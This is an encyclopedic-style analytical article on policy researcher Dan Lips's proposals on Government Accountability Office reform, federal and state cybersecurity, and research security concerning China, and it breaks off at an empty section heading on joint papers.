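# Dan Lips on AI, Cybersecurity and National Security Policy

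## Dan Lips's career and his proposals for the Government Accountability Office

Dan Lips is an American policy researcher who works on congressional oversight, cybersecurity, research security, education and the government's preparation for artificial intelligence. He is a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a Washington think tank. He writes mostly for Congress, and his testimony, short papers and op-eds typically ask lawmakers to use a power they already have, such as setting a budget or ordering a report.

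Lips worked at federal and state think tanks from 2000 to 2010, mainly on education policy, including time as a senior policy analyst at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute. He was also an FBI analyst, working on cybersecurity and intelligence, before moving to Congress. From 2011 to 2019 he was on the staff of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, where he worked on cybersecurity legislation. Until 2015 he served under Tom Coburn, an Oklahoma Republican known for tracking down wasteful spending, and he was lead staff author of Coburn's last report on the Department of Homeland Security. After a period at the Internet Security Alliance, he joined FAI, which was then called Lincoln Network. Lincoln Network (2019) announced him that October as its director of cyber and national security policy.

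Biographies of Lips differ on his current title. The Federalist Society still lists him as Head of Policy and a senior fellow, but its page is undated and the newest articles on it are from about 2023. Lips used the title Head of Policy before a House subcommittee in September 2023 and again in April 2024, in *GAO FY2025 Appropriations* (2024). By June 2025, in *Locking in the DOGE Cuts*, Lips (2025) called himself only a senior fellow. He did the same in May 2026, in *Advanced Talent Development at the National Science Foundation* (2026), and his Foundation for American Innovation profile, *Dan Lips*, also lists only that title.

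FAI is a nonprofit that started in Silicon Valley in 2014 as Lincoln Labs. It took its current name in 2023. Lips testified for it that April, when it was still called Lincoln Network, in *Funding the Government Accountability Office* (2023), and again in September, when it was FAI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *About* page lists conservative grant-makers such as the Bradley and Sarah Scaife foundations among its supporters, but also the Hewlett Foundation, Arnold Ventures and two cryptocurrency foundations, Ethereum and Filecoin. Under the "open voice policy" described on the same page, staff may disagree with one another in public, and FAI generally takes no position as an institution. The proposals below are therefore Lips's own, or his and a co-author's, and his colleagues may well oppose them.

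### How an audit becomes a recommendation

Since 2019, Lips has focused partly on the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the nonpartisan agency that audits federal programs for Congress. His later arguments about network defence and research grants rely on its findings.

Congress created GAO in 1921 and put it in the legislative branch, independent of the departments it audits. Its head, the Comptroller General, serves a single 15-year term. Congress proposes candidates, the president nominates one, and the Senate confirms the nominee. Gene Dodaro's term ended in December 2025, and according to GAO's *Orice W. Brown Biography* (2026), he appointed his deputy, Orice Brown, as acting Comptroller General from December 30.

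Congressional requests and mandates take 95 percent or more of GAO's resources, according to *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026). Mandates, which are audits ordered in a law or in the report accompanying one, make up about half of the ongoing work. At the September 2023 hearing recorded in the Committee on House Administration's *Legislative Branch Advancement* (2024), Dodaro said that GAO handles mandates first, then requests from committee chairs and from the senior minority member of each committee. Requests from ordinary members come last, and he said GAO had lacked the staff to take those for some time.

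GAO's auditors publish a report, usually with recommendations for the agency concerned. If fixing the problem requires a new law, GAO addresses a "matter for congressional consideration" to Congress instead. GAO cannot make anyone act, but Dodaro told the subcommittee that agencies adopt most recommendations voluntarily. Each year he wrote to the head of every department about recommendations that were still open (not yet carried out), marking a few as priorities. When an agency balked, his staff helped committees write the change into a bill.

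In *Legislative Branch Advancement*, his written testimony for that hearing, Lips (2023) counted 5,001 open GAO recommendations, including 525 priority recommendations. Agencies had carried out 77 percent of recommendations within four years, just short of GAO's 80 percent target. More than 1,300 of the open recommendations were over four years old, and in GAO's experience, recommendations that old are less likely to be carried out.

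Much of the stock of 5,000 open recommendations probably reflects ordinary delay rather than neglect. In *Testimony of Dan Lips before the U.S. House of Representatives*, Lips (2020) cited GAO figures showing that agencies had carried out 21 percent of the recommendations made in fiscal 2015 after one year, 40 percent after two, 56 percent after three and 77 percent after four. If GAO issued 1,500 recommendations a year (it made 1,833 in fiscal 2025) and agencies always moved at that pace, roughly 3,700 open recommendations would be less than four years old at any moment. That is about what remains of the 5,001 after subtracting the 1,300 older ones. Those older recommendations are a better measure of failure than the much larger number Lips leads with.

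Dodaro said the recommendations stay open because most of the big savings require legislation. His example was Medicare, the federal health program for older people, which pays more for a visit to a doctor attached to a hospital than for the same service in a private practice. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, estimated that equalizing the rates would save $141 billion over ten years. Health care, Dodaro said, "has got a lobby." He named the Defense Department and the agency that runs Medicare as the slowest to act.

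### Putting a price on the backlog

In 2022 Congress told GAO to say what all this delay costs. One order was in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2023, which took in a bill by Representatives Derek Kilmer and William Timmons. Another was in the text accompanying that year's spending law. (Lips's written testimony dates the defense act to December 2023, three months after he gave it. It became law in December 2022, and Lips had the year right in 2025.)

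GAO replied in June 2023 with a simulation-based estimate that closing every open recommendation and matter would produce between $92 billion and $182 billion in measurable benefits. The median was about $131 billion, and 80 percent of the simulated outcomes fell within the range. Lips thought this avoided the question. He wanted a list showing which recommendations would save money and how much, with the rest marked "cannot be estimated." He also noticed that the simulation left out specific estimates, such as the $141 billion for Medicare, and inferred that the true total must be well above $182 billion.

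That inference is right in direction, since GAO itself warned that its figure was likely too low. But Congress has declined to make the Medicare change, so it would be misleading to call that item a cost of slow bureaucracy.

Dodaro also responded about the itemized list, saying that committees tell him a GAO estimate is nice to have but only CBO's counts. He did not want to duplicate the official scorekeeper's work, so GAO gives orders of magnitude (tens of millions, billions) and leaves the precise figure until there is a bill for CBO to score. This seems a fair account of how Congress works, but it doesn't answer Lips's complaint, because a committee deciding which bill to draft needs a rough ranking before the bill exists. GAO has since repeated the exercise and reported larger totals of $106 billion to $208 billion in 2024 and $132 billion to $251 billion as of October 2025.

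### What the return on investment measures

The figure Lips quotes most is GAO's return on investment. In 2023 it was about $112 for each dollar of funding, calculated by dividing $1.31 trillion in financial benefits since 2002 by $11.7 billion in funding.

A "financial benefit" is a cost saved, a cost avoided or revenue gained after Congress or an agency acts on a GAO recommendation. GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report* for fiscal 2025 includes $16.6 billion from the Small Business Administration's tighter fraud controls on a pandemic loan program and $15.7 billion from a change in how the health department checks the cost of state Medicaid experiments. GAO had urged the Medicaid change since 2002, and the department made it in 2022.

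Each entry depends on how much money the change saved and how much of the credit belongs to GAO. Dodaro said that most of the savings are based on third-party estimates. GAO's share of the credit is harder to establish, because nobody can observe what the Small Business Administration would have done about fraud without an auditor's letter. GAO also assigns the credit itself. Lips has acknowledged this, calling the estimates "self-reported" in 2020, and he now wants CBO to review the method every year.

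Another problem with using the ratio to argue for a bigger budget, as Lips did for years, is that an average return of $112 per dollar is weak evidence of what the next dollar would bring. Four items make up about two thirds of the $62.7 billion total for 2025: the two above, $5 billion from faster radioactive waste cleanup, and $4 billion from a classified defense program. Ten more auditors might or might not find another item that large.

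### The Coburn amendment

Lips's main evidence that Congress can raise GAO's output is a 2010 amendment that his former boss, Coburn, attached to a bill raising the federal debt limit. The Senate passed the amendment 94 to 0. It required GAO to look for programs and offices with duplicate goals, and to report each year on what the duplication cost and what to merge, eliminate or defund.

According to Lips, GAO declined the job when Coburn's staff asked, so Coburn took the matter to the Senate floor. Dodaro later called the duty "the gift that keeps on giving." The credited benefits reached $262 billion by 2019, about $600 billion by 2023 and about $725 billion by March 2025. By then, Congress and agencies had fully addressed 1,460 of 2,049 recommendations. Lips told the subcommittee that GAO's people "need to be pushed sometimes to deliver what Congress wants."

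Lips's account of the reluctance is second-hand, which weakens the story's support for the lesson. He joined Coburn in 2011, after the vote, and said openly that he was relying on former colleagues. Dodaro's testimony also suggests some willingness afterward. He said he had added cost savings and new revenue to the annual report without any legal duty to do so.

The money is even harder to attribute to the amendment. In 2020 Lips compared an average return of $84 for 1999 to 2010 with $126 for 2011 to 2018, and offered the amendment as one change that happened in between. But the Senate also confirmed Dodaro in December 2010, so the new mandate and a newly confirmed chief arrived almost together. Ordinary audits would also surely have found some of GAO's $725 billion under another heading. In the post *Congress Should Conduct Oversight of GAO during Its Leadership Transition*, Lips (2026)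 and a co-author wrote that the government could have missed out on $750 billion without Coburn, which assumes that ordinary audits would have found none of it. The sum is also wrong, because GAO's own report gives $725 billion, the figure the post quotes a few lines earlier.

The best test of the lesson is the 2022 defense act, in which Congress pushed GAO again. The act told GAO to publish "any known costs" of ignoring priority recommendations, "if applicable". GAO summarized its open matters for Congress and gave only a few examples of savings. The requirement mostly failed to get what Lips wanted, arguably because its wording let GAO decide which costs were known. Coburn's text, by contrast, named the product and made it annual. Precise drafting therefore seems to matter at least as much as an order's legal force. Lips partly concedes this when he asks Congress to press GAO for a fuller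 answer.

The House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026) reports that the committee approved the Duplication Scoring Act, which would have GAO check certain bills for overlap with existing programs before they pass.

### Deadlines, estimates and money

In 2023 Lips gave the subcommittee six proposals. Three concern improper payments, GAO's technology team and a new unit to review regulations, and the other three address the backlog.

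Lips wanted GAO to set a target completion date for every new recommendation, an idea he took from a 2015 Deloitte study of 26 years of GAO reports. GAO could not punish an agency for missing a date, and a date would not overcome opposition from a hospital lobby. But dates would distinguish late recommendations from recent ones, which the figure of 5,000 does not. House appropriators requested a pilot project in 2024. Twenty months later, Lips and his co-author could find no sign that it had begun. They described the pilot as mandated by Congress, but the request was in a House committee report, which has less force than Coburn's statute.

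Lips has since revised his proposal for a savings estimate for each recommendation to address Dodaro's objection about CBO. In *Increasing GAO's Return on Investment and Achieving Fiscal Savings*, Lips (2026) asked House appropriators to have CBO itself publish estimates for significant open recommendations. This addresses whose estimate would be official, but CBO would still have to estimate the savings from changes that nobody has yet drafted as bills. Dodaro said the official estimate is normally made once a bill has been drafted.

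The third remedy was money. Lips backed GAO's full request of $860 million for fiscal 2024, an increase of about $69 million.

He also urged Congress to reauthorize GAO, meaning to reopen and update the law that governs it. Dodaro advised great caution because the president would have to sign such a bill, which would give the executive branch a say in how GAO audits it. Lips answered later in the hearing that GAO is reluctant to admit to gaps in its powers because doing so weakens its position when it negotiates with agencies for records. Both points are plausible, but Dodaro's has looked stronger since 2025, for reasons discussed below.

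### From a larger budget to harder questions

In March 2020, Lips's message to House appropriators was almost entirely supportive of GAO. He asked them to give it $706 million, a 12 percent increase, and pointed out that its staff had fallen by about a third from more than 5,000 thirty years earlier. He attributed unanswered recommendations to agencies and to thin staffing.

Lips began criticizing GAO in summer 2023 with his op-ed in The Hill, *When the watchdog won't bark*, which called the agency risk-averse and repeated the staffers' joke that all its reports conclude "progress made, challenges remain." He still supported its full budget request the following April. His tone had changed by January 2026, when he and Soren Dayton wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Reforming GAO for the Twenty-First Century* that GAO's own metrics showed declining impact, and proposed ten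 reforms. The February post turned this criticism into questions for Brown, who was about to testify to the House oversight committee.

The central charge is that the return has fallen. Whether it has, and by how much, depends heavily on the years compared. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* (2025), for instance, reported a $76 return for 2024 and a six-year average of $123.

| Fiscal years | Return per dollar | Who quoted it |
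|---|---|---|
| 1999–2010 | $84 | Lips, 2020 |
| 2011–2018 | $126 | Lips, 2020 |
| 2018–2023 | $145 | Subcommittee chair, in the Committee on House Administration record |
| Six years to 2024 | $123 | GAO, 2025 |
| Ten years to 2025 | $116 | GAO, 2026 |
| Five years to 2025 | $79 | Lips, 2026 |
| 2025 alone | $68 | GAO, 2026 |

GAO reported a return of $338 for 2019, largely because of a single $136 billion saving on a weapons purchase. In 2020 Lips left that year out of his average as an outlier, but in 2026 he compared the five-year figure with a ten-year average that includes it. By a rough calculation, the ten-year average without 2019 drops to somewhere in the nineties, so more than half of the gap he points to disappears. There is still a real decline, since recent years are far below his own $126 average for 2011 to 2018, which already excludes the outlier.

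GAO says its performance has been "consistent over the past five years", at an average of $64.5 billion a year. That is true in dollars, and compatible with Lips's complaint, because those five years are the low ones. GAO has also begun to report the share of recommendations carried out within five years instead of four. The longer window will tend to raise that share, and it makes new figures harder to compare with earlier ones just when Lips wants a baseline for judging the next Comptroller General.

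The case for blaming remote work is weak. The January paper reports that "some question" whether the decline is linked to widespread telework, which a 2023 union agreement made permanent, and that headquarters is often largely empty. Neither the paper's summary nor the post offers evidence of a link, and the timing counts against one. Agencies carry out only about a fifth of recommendations within a year, so the savings GAO recorded in 2021 or 2022 came mostly from audits done before pandemic telework began. The post's request for attendance data is reasonable, but the data would be more useful for explaining GAO's return in 2027 than in 2022.

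The missing file is a smaller but more solid issue. The post originally described GAO's public list of open recommendations as taken down. According to a correction, the list is still online, one agency at a time, but the single downloadable file covering the whole government is gone. FAI filed a records request for that file in December 2025. Without it, an outsider cannot easily count how many of the 5,300 recommendations now open are more than ten years old, the number that would best support Lips's argument.

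Even so, Lips was not an ally of those who wanted to cut GAO. In June 2025 House Republicans proposed $415.4 million for the agency, $396.5 million less than the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Deep Cuts to GAO Proposed in House Legislative Spending Measure* (2025). The subcommittee approved the proposal 6 to 4 on party lines. Democrats called the cut retribution, according to Roll Call's *House subcommittee advances Legislative Branch spending bill* (2025). GAO had ruled that President Trump illegally withheld money Congress had appropriated, a practice called impoundment, which GAO polices under a 1974 law. MeriTalk reported that Dodaro warned appropriators of "grave, pervasive" effects.

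Lips opposed the cut within days in an op-ed for The Hill, *Congress should reform the Government Accountability Office, not gut it* (2025). He wrote that GAO was following the law on impoundment and that Republicans who disliked the law should change it. He agreed with them that the agency needed reform, and cited the 30 percent of recommendations that agencies were "ignoring", though agencies may only be late in making those changes. The cut did not become law. Brown's figures show GAO's appropriation for fiscal 2026 flat at $811.9 million, with its staff shrinking as costs rise.

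In their January 2026 paper, Lips and Dayton take the op-ed's argument to its conclusion. They would remove GAO's power to enforce the impoundment law, including its right to sue, and have Congress either enforce the law itself or create a fast procedure for enforcing it. This might well restore some Republican goodwill. But a Congress run by the president's own party would then be the only body protecting its spending power from him, and the 6 to 4 vote gives little reason to expect it to try very hard. The vote also supports Dodaro's warning about opening GAO's statute, because the people who would rewrite it now include some who want a weaker auditor.

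Lips's 2026 requests concern GAO's duties. Along with the CBO review, he asks for a list of mandates to repeal, partnerships with state governments against fraud, a pilot testing whether programs do what Congress intended, and yearly advice on rescissions (cancellations of money already appropriated). Asking for more reports and fewer mandates at once creates some tension. The rescission advice also looks risky for an agency he wants kept out of partisan fights. At the 2023 hearing, the Republican chair worried that GAO could seem partisan merely by suggesting legislation, and Dodaro assured her that he did so only on safe subjects like fraud, unless a committee asked.

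On April 30, 2026, a House subcommittee voted for another cut, of $200 million, according to POGO's *Weakening GAO Harms Taxpayers and Decreases Accountability* (2026), a letter to the appropriations committees. Two weeks later, Lips sent Senate appropriators testimony that the Foundation for American Innovation published as *Achieving Fiscal Savings at GAO* (2026). It repeats the five requests. Unlike his testimony in 2020, 2023 and 2024, it does not ask for a budget increase or endorse the one GAO had requested.

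## Cybersecurity of federal, state and local government

Each federal agency is responsible for protecting its own computers. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, which Lips worked on as a Senate aide, requires every agency to run an information security program and report on it each year. For civilian agencies, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) oversees security policy, while the Department of Homeland Security monitors how agencies carry it out and gives them technical help. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can also order a civilian agency to fix a security flaw. The Defense Department protects military networks.

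The Department of Homeland Security had done much of this job since 2010, when the Obama administration delegated it, and the 2014 act wrote that role into law. Sixteen days after the act became law, Lips's boss, Coburn (2015), concluded in *A Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Missions and Performance* that the department was struggling with the cybersecurity duties it already had. Lips was the report's lead staff author.

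### How EINSTEIN works

Much of the report's criticism concerned EINSTEIN, the department's system for detecting and blocking intrusions into civilian federal networks. EINSTEIN, which dates from 2003, scans the traffic between an agency and the internet and compares it with signatures, which are patterns from earlier attacks, such as fragments of known malicious code or internet addresses that hackers have used. When the first two versions find a match, they alert analysts, who review the traffic and write new signatures. The third version can also cut off the intruder automatically.

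EINSTEIN let through any attack that wasn't on its list of signatures. Attacks that used new code or exploited unreported flaws matched no signature, and altering old code could have the same effect. Coburn warned that such changing malware "can be effectively impossible to detect." EINSTEIN also could not read encrypted traffic. Because every extra signature slowed the connection, the department had to leave some older threats off the list.

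The report also criticized EINSTEIN's companion program, Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM), which supplies tools that search an agency's network for weak passwords, missing software updates and unauthorized devices. By October 2014 the government had placed only about $59 million in orders under the program's contracts, mostly for Homeland Security itself. Coburn considered these precautions worthwhile but too basic to stop a foreign state.

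Congress nevertheless made EINSTEIN mandatory for civilian agencies in December 2015. Lips worked on that law too, and later recalled that the department pushed hard for it despite serious questions about the system's usefulness. Congress also told the department to assess tools "beyond signature-based detection" and deploy them "when appropriate." In 2018 GAO found that the department still planned to add software that could spot unusual activity, but only by the end of 2022, seven years after the law. Lips blames the department, but the law's drafting deserves some of the blame because "when appropriate" let the department choose its own pace, much as "if applicable" later let GAO decide which savings to publish.

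### SolarWinds and the $16 billion

In December 2020 SolarWinds, a company that sells network management software, announced that a foreign state had probably tampered with its product. The breach put 18,000 customers at risk, including federal agencies. Intelligence agencies came to believe that Russia had probably read emails at the Treasury, the State Department and Homeland Security, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Lawmakers Say Overhaul Needed to Protect Fed Agencies from Foreign Hacks*. EINSTEIN did not detect the hack because the hackers had used new code.

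Lips responded within days in Lincoln Network's *Rethinking the Future of US Cybersecurity After the Latest Data Breach* (2020). He quoted the 2015 warning and asked whether CISA, with a $1.5 billion budget and 2,700 positions, had too much to do. Its duties then included defending networks, inspecting chemical plants and promoting school safety. He suggested narrowing them and perhaps taking CISA out of Homeland Security. He also wrote that "additional federal spending is justified."

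Nine months later, Lips (2021) argued in *Congress Is Warning That the Federal Government Remains Vulnerable to Cyberattacks*, published by the legal site Lawfare, that billions of dollars in spending had failed to protect agencies from Russia and China. A bipartisan Senate staff report had just given large agencies an average grade of C-minus. A CISA official had testified that EINSTEIN's technology had "grown somewhat stale." Homeland Security had spent $180 million on CDM for its own networks, but its inspector general found that parts of the department weren't using it effectively. Lips thought one underlying problem was that nobody was in charge. CISA was one component of a department with many other missions, and the new National Cyber Director in the White House had little money or staff.

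The article's subtitle puts the spending at more than $16 billion, but the government had probably spent well under that by 2021. Lips added over $6 billion for EINSTEIN to over $10 billion that he said CDM had cost "to date." But GAO's *Network Monitoring Program Needs Further Guidance and Actions* (2025) describes the $10 billion as CDM's estimated cost through 2031, and Lips's article calls the EINSTEIN figure a lifecycle cost.

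His main point still holds after the correction, because SolarWinds is strong evidence that signature matching fails against a capable state. It is weaker evidence that the money spent on EINSTEIN was wasted, since Homeland Security had always said the system would never block every attack. A filter for known threats may still be worth having because so many attackers reuse old methods. Congress would need to know how many attacks EINSTEIN stopped and at what cost to judge that, and Lips doesn't give those figures.

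### Conflicting rules for the states

In 2021 Lips also testified before a Senate subcommittee whose members were interested in a new cybersecurity grant program for states and localities. The immediate worry was ransomware, which criminals use to lock an organization's data and demand payment. Lips cited an estimate of 65,000 such attacks on American organizations in 2020, more than seven an hour. He made four recommendations, none of which required new funding right away.

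Lips began with federal rules, under which a state that uses federal tax, Social Security or health data has to follow the security requirements of each agency that supplies it. GAO's *Selected Federal Agencies Need to Coordinate on Requirements and Assessments of States* (2020) compared the rules of four agencies and found that between 49 and 79 percent of requirements had conflicting parameters. For instance, one agency might allow more failed log-ons than another before locking a user out. OMB had issued guidance for agencies to coordinate but did not enforce it, so Lips wanted Congress to direct OMB to make them harmonize their rules.

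Lips relied on Oklahoma for evidence of the burden that federal rules place on states. Reese (2018), the state's chief information officer, told a House subcommittee about the burden on his office, which Lips put at 10,712 hours of compliance work a year, or about five full-time employees. Route Fifty's *NASCIO pushes to harmonize federal regulations* (2018) reported that Reese's staff also had to persuade other state agencies that a shared computer system would satisfy their federal partners.

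The compliance burden varied widely from state to state. StateScoop reports 11,160 hours for Maine, 2,760 a year for Colorado and 14,580 over three years for Kansas. These totals cover all compliance work, including work that states would still have to do under a single set of rules. States can also resolve many of the conflicts by following the stricter rule, since a state that locks accounts after three failed attempts also satisfies a rule that allows five. But it still has to prove this to each agency's auditors separately. Sharing audit results might therefore save more time than making every rule identical, and agencies would agree to it more readily.

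Nextgov's *Auditors Call on OMB to Ensure Agencies Coordinate on State Cybersecurity Requirements* (2020) reports that all four agencies told GAO their differing requirements were necessary, and that the Internal Revenue Service rejected GAO's recommendation to coordinate with the others. In January 2026 the states' chief information officers were still asking Congress to streamline federal cybersecurity standards, and in November GAO listed harmonizing requirements among its options for policymakers.

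### Old grants or new ones

Lips's second recommendation was that states use their existing federal grants before Congress created another program. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) was awarding more than $1 billion a year for homeland security. The Department of Homeland Security had required recipients to spend 5 percent of this on cybersecurity, and in February 2021 it announced an increase to 7.5 percent. OMB had reported that states had not spent $2.7 billion of the $5.3 billion they received from the two main grant programs between 2015 and 2020. Lips argued that Congress could require a larger share for cybersecurity and that states could use the unspent money immediately.

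Coburn's investigations gave Lips some support. They had found that FEMA did not effectively track what its grants achieved and that the money often paid for routine local expenses. John Katko, the senior Republican on the House homeland security committee, also favored using existing antiterrorism funds for cybersecurity.

Unspent money is not necessarily available, because a state may have promised it to a county or signed a contract for equipment long before paying the bill. The $5.3 billion averages nearly $900 million a year over six years, so $2.7 billion is about three years' worth of grants, and states normally have around three years to spend each award. Most of the balance could therefore be ordinary delay, as with GAO's backlog of open recommendations. Lips was right to ask Congress to find out how much was available, since that should be settled before anyone counts on the money.

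Small governments also object that under a general homeland security grant, a town that wants network monitoring competes with police and fire departments that want equipment, and it may have no cybersecurity staff to argue its case.

In the infrastructure law of November 2021, Congress created the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, worth $1 billion over four years. States had to direct at least 80 percent of the money to local services. Homeland Security would have had to reserve about a quarter of the older grants for cybersecurity to provide the same $250 million a year. The program was generally well received, although some recipients complained about having to contribute matching funds, according to SC Media's *State and local governments request $300 million for cybersecurity grants* (2026).

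The program lapsed at the end of September 2025. Congress reauthorized it that November, until January 30, 2026, but added no money for new grants, according to StateTech's *Congress revives state and local cyber grants* (2025). The House passed a longer renewal, the PILLAR Act, which would fund the program through 2033. The bill stalled in the Senate, according to Quinlan's *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO's congressional priorities* (2026), and Congress still had not renewed the program by September 2026. In November, technology officials from Florida, New York and Tennessee pressed for renewal, arguing in StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026) that smaller governments need the help against faster, AI-powered attacks.

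This history gives Lips a better argument than the unspent balances did. A fixed share of the older grants for cybersecurity would not have needed separate renewal, so the money could have continued while Congress argued about the new program.

### Threat information and long-term needs

Lips also asked the government to share more useful information about threats. A 2015 law set up a voluntary system for companies and agencies to exchange warnings and gave legal protection to companies that take part. Only about 200 nonfederal organizations had joined by 2018, and the department's inspector general found "limited progress" on the quality of the warnings. Lips wanted agencies to act on such findings and to warn states about weaknesses in products they might buy. He also wanted a shorter list of priorities for organizations that could not follow all of the more than 100 recommendations in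 the government's cybersecurity framework.

CISA has done some of this. It now publishes a catalog of software flaws that hackers are exploiting, which is close to the priority list Lips had in mind. In 2023 GAO reported that CISA had improved its sharing platform and made agreements with 15 threat intelligence companies to make the platform easier to use. Nothing suggests that either step came from his testimony.

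The federal government has withdrawn some of its funding from the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which gave free monitoring and other help to 18,000 state and local organizations and operators of critical infrastructure. Senator Mark Warner has proposed restoring the money, according to GovTech's *Senate Bill Would Restore Federal Funding for MS-ISAC* (2026). The 2015 cyber information-sharing law remains in force through short extensions, the latest of which runs only to December 11, 2026, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

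The last recommendation was a strategic review of the country's long-term cybersecurity spending needs. Lips compared President Biden's request of $9.4 billion for civilian agencies' cybersecurity with $753 billion for defense. He also mentioned $175 billion in improper payments (payments that should not have been made, or were made in the wrong amount) in fiscal 2019. These figures show that cybersecurity is a small part of the budget, but not whether it should be larger. Reducing the rate of improper payments would also take years, and Congress could spend the savings on anything.

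The reviews underway in 2026 are narrower than the one Lips proposed. CISA has given itself a year to review its own capabilities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). House Democrats have introduced a bill to require an assessment of its workforce (Starks, 2026, *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce*). Neither review would compare cybersecurity with the rest of the national security budget.

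### CISA in 2026

Lips appears to have published no article devoted to cybersecurity since his Lawfare piece in September 2021, so we can only guess his view of the cuts to CISA. The cuts have worsened the mismatch he described in 2020 between the agency's staff and its duties. Greig (2026) reports in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* that nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of the workforce, have left since President Trump returned to office. That implies a little over 2,000 remain, fewer than the 2,700 positions Lips already thought too few. CISA's acting director planned to hire about 300 people, while the administration's budget for fiscal 2027 proposed eliminating nearly 900 more positions.

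Montgomery (2026), a retired admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told a House subcommittee in April that CISA was operating at less than half its capacity. His evidence was CISA's estimate that 40 percent of posts in key mission areas were vacant, which still leaves 60 percent filled. In June, House appropriators trimmed the agency's budget while directing it to sustain or expand nearly all of its missions, according to the foundation's *5 Reasons Why CISA Is Indispensable to America's Cyber Defense* (2026).

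Federal cybersecurity technology has improved more than staffing. CISA now relies on CDM and the Cyber Analytics and Data System, a successor to EINSTEIN, to see which devices and software are on federal networks and where they are vulnerable. In GAO's 2025 survey, 22 of 23 civilian agencies said CDM helped reduce their exposure to known weaknesses, whereas in 2014 hardly any agency was buying the tools. But 21 of the 23 had not fully installed CDM's network security and data protection features. CISA had also not finished its work on endpoint detection, which watches individual computers for suspicious behavior and can catch some attacks that have no signature. The Senate staff report that Lips cited in 2021 had recommended helping agencies buy such tools.

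Meanwhile, AI has helped attackers. Greig reported that federal agencies warned in August 2026 of an "active threat" to critical infrastructure from hackers using AI-generated scripts to exploit software flaws. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes one attacker who used a team of AI agents to test malicious code against different security products and find ways around them. Software can now do much of the work of disguising an attack, which makes the weakness that Coburn's report identified easier to exploit.

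The same GAO report also describes a low-skilled attacker who used commercial AI services in February 2026 to break into devices with stolen credentials. The attacker succeeded where passwords were weak and no second form of identification was required. Basic precautions matter more when AI lets unskilled criminals try every poorly protected network, even though, as Coburn's report rightly said, they are unlikely to stop a determined foreign state. Many of those networks belong to towns and school districts, which strengthens the case for the dedicated grants that Lips wanted Congress to put off.

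## Research security and competition with China

Research security is the effort to stop foreign governments from exploiting research that the United States pays for. It has to work within an open system. Under a longstanding presidential directive, the government does not restrict "fundamental research", work that scientists intend to publish, unless it involves classified information. Lips doesn't propose ending that openness, but he thinks agencies know far too little about the people they fund.

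His articles cover three problems that need different remedies. Theft, such as hacking a laboratory or walking out with trade secrets, is already a crime. Open collaboration, in which American and Chinese scientists work together and publish the results, is generally legal. Most foreign payments to American universities are also legal, although universities must report the large ones to the Department of Education.

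Lips sometimes describes open collaboration as theft. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The U.S. Should Secure Federally Funded Research* (2024), he wrote that research funded by the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies "is being stolen." Much of his evidence consisted of papers that named their Chinese co-authors. When an interviewer for Federal News Network suggested that this was access rather than theft, Lips agreed and called it "a partnership essentially."

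### Screening applicants

A scientist applying for a federal grant now has to list all funding, affiliations and in-kind support on standard forms. The agency checks applicants against federal databases before it makes an award. Lips considers this check the first weak point, and in a January 2024 Fox News op-ed, *Why is US funding research to help China win the AI arms race?*, he called the process "broken."

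Lips relied on a GAO report from the same month. By his account, the Treasury Department told GAO that the records agencies use for screening lacked basic details such as physical addresses and dates of birth, which lets applicants hide their identities. USASpending.gov, the public website on federal spending, lacked them too. Agencies also weren't sharing what they knew about applicants' foreign ties, so GAO wanted the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to lead an effort to fix that.

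### The UCLA case

Lips's example was Song-Chun Zhu, an AI researcher who became a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 2002 and moved to China in 2020. Zhu now runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the Chinese state backs. Lips wrote that House Republicans were investigating $30 million in federal funding for Zhu, and that the National Science Foundation (NSF) had learned of his work with the Chinese government only after awarding him money.

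The figure came from a Newsweek investigation, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C, China Select Committees Launch Inquiry into Taxpayer Funding Streams*. It covers grants for projects Zhu led over his career. The Pentagon told Newsweek that these grants involved many researchers, as McKenzie (2024) noted in *Republicans Launch Research Security Probe into Former UCLA Scientist*. NSF said it became aware of the risks "near the end range" of Zhu's funding, which supports Lips's account.

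Only $1.2 million of the total came after Zhu's move, in two grants that the Office of Naval Research awarded in 2021 to a project the committees described as "once led by" him. UCLA did not respond when The Washington Times (2024) asked about the case, but it later told House investigators that Zhu had received no outside research money through the university since going on unpaid leave in November 2020, and that he retired in October 2022. Both accounts could be true if colleagues had taken over the project, so the 2021 grants are weak evidence that the Navy kept funding Zhu after he moved to Beijing.

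NSF and the Pentagon knew who Zhu was, so missing addresses and birth dates don't explain the case either. Better records of that kind would help more with obscure foreign applicants than with a tenured professor in Los Angeles. The agencies lacked, or failed to act on, information about his appointments in China, including his membership since 2010 of the Thousand Talents Plan, a Chinese program for recruiting scientists from abroad. Knowing about these ties might not have stopped the funding, because Congress only began to worry about such programs in 2019, and a general ban on funding members of "malign" ones was not due to start until August 2024.

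It is also unclear what a stricter grant process would have kept from China. According to a Georgetown University report cited by the Washington Times, Zhu's institute had recruited more than 30 foreign-trained scientists, many of them from his team at UCLA. Their skills were probably more useful to the institute than any document, and they could legally take those skills with them. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), made a similar point about the case in CSET's *Pentagon Faces Questions for Funding Top Chinese AI Scientist*: "we don't embargo basic science in any field."

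Zhu's departure was atypical of his field. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* cites a Carnegie Endowment study of 100 leading AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 still worked at American institutions and ten had left for Chinese companies or universities. The same article reports that the number of scientists across all fields returning to China rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022.

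### Counting joint papers

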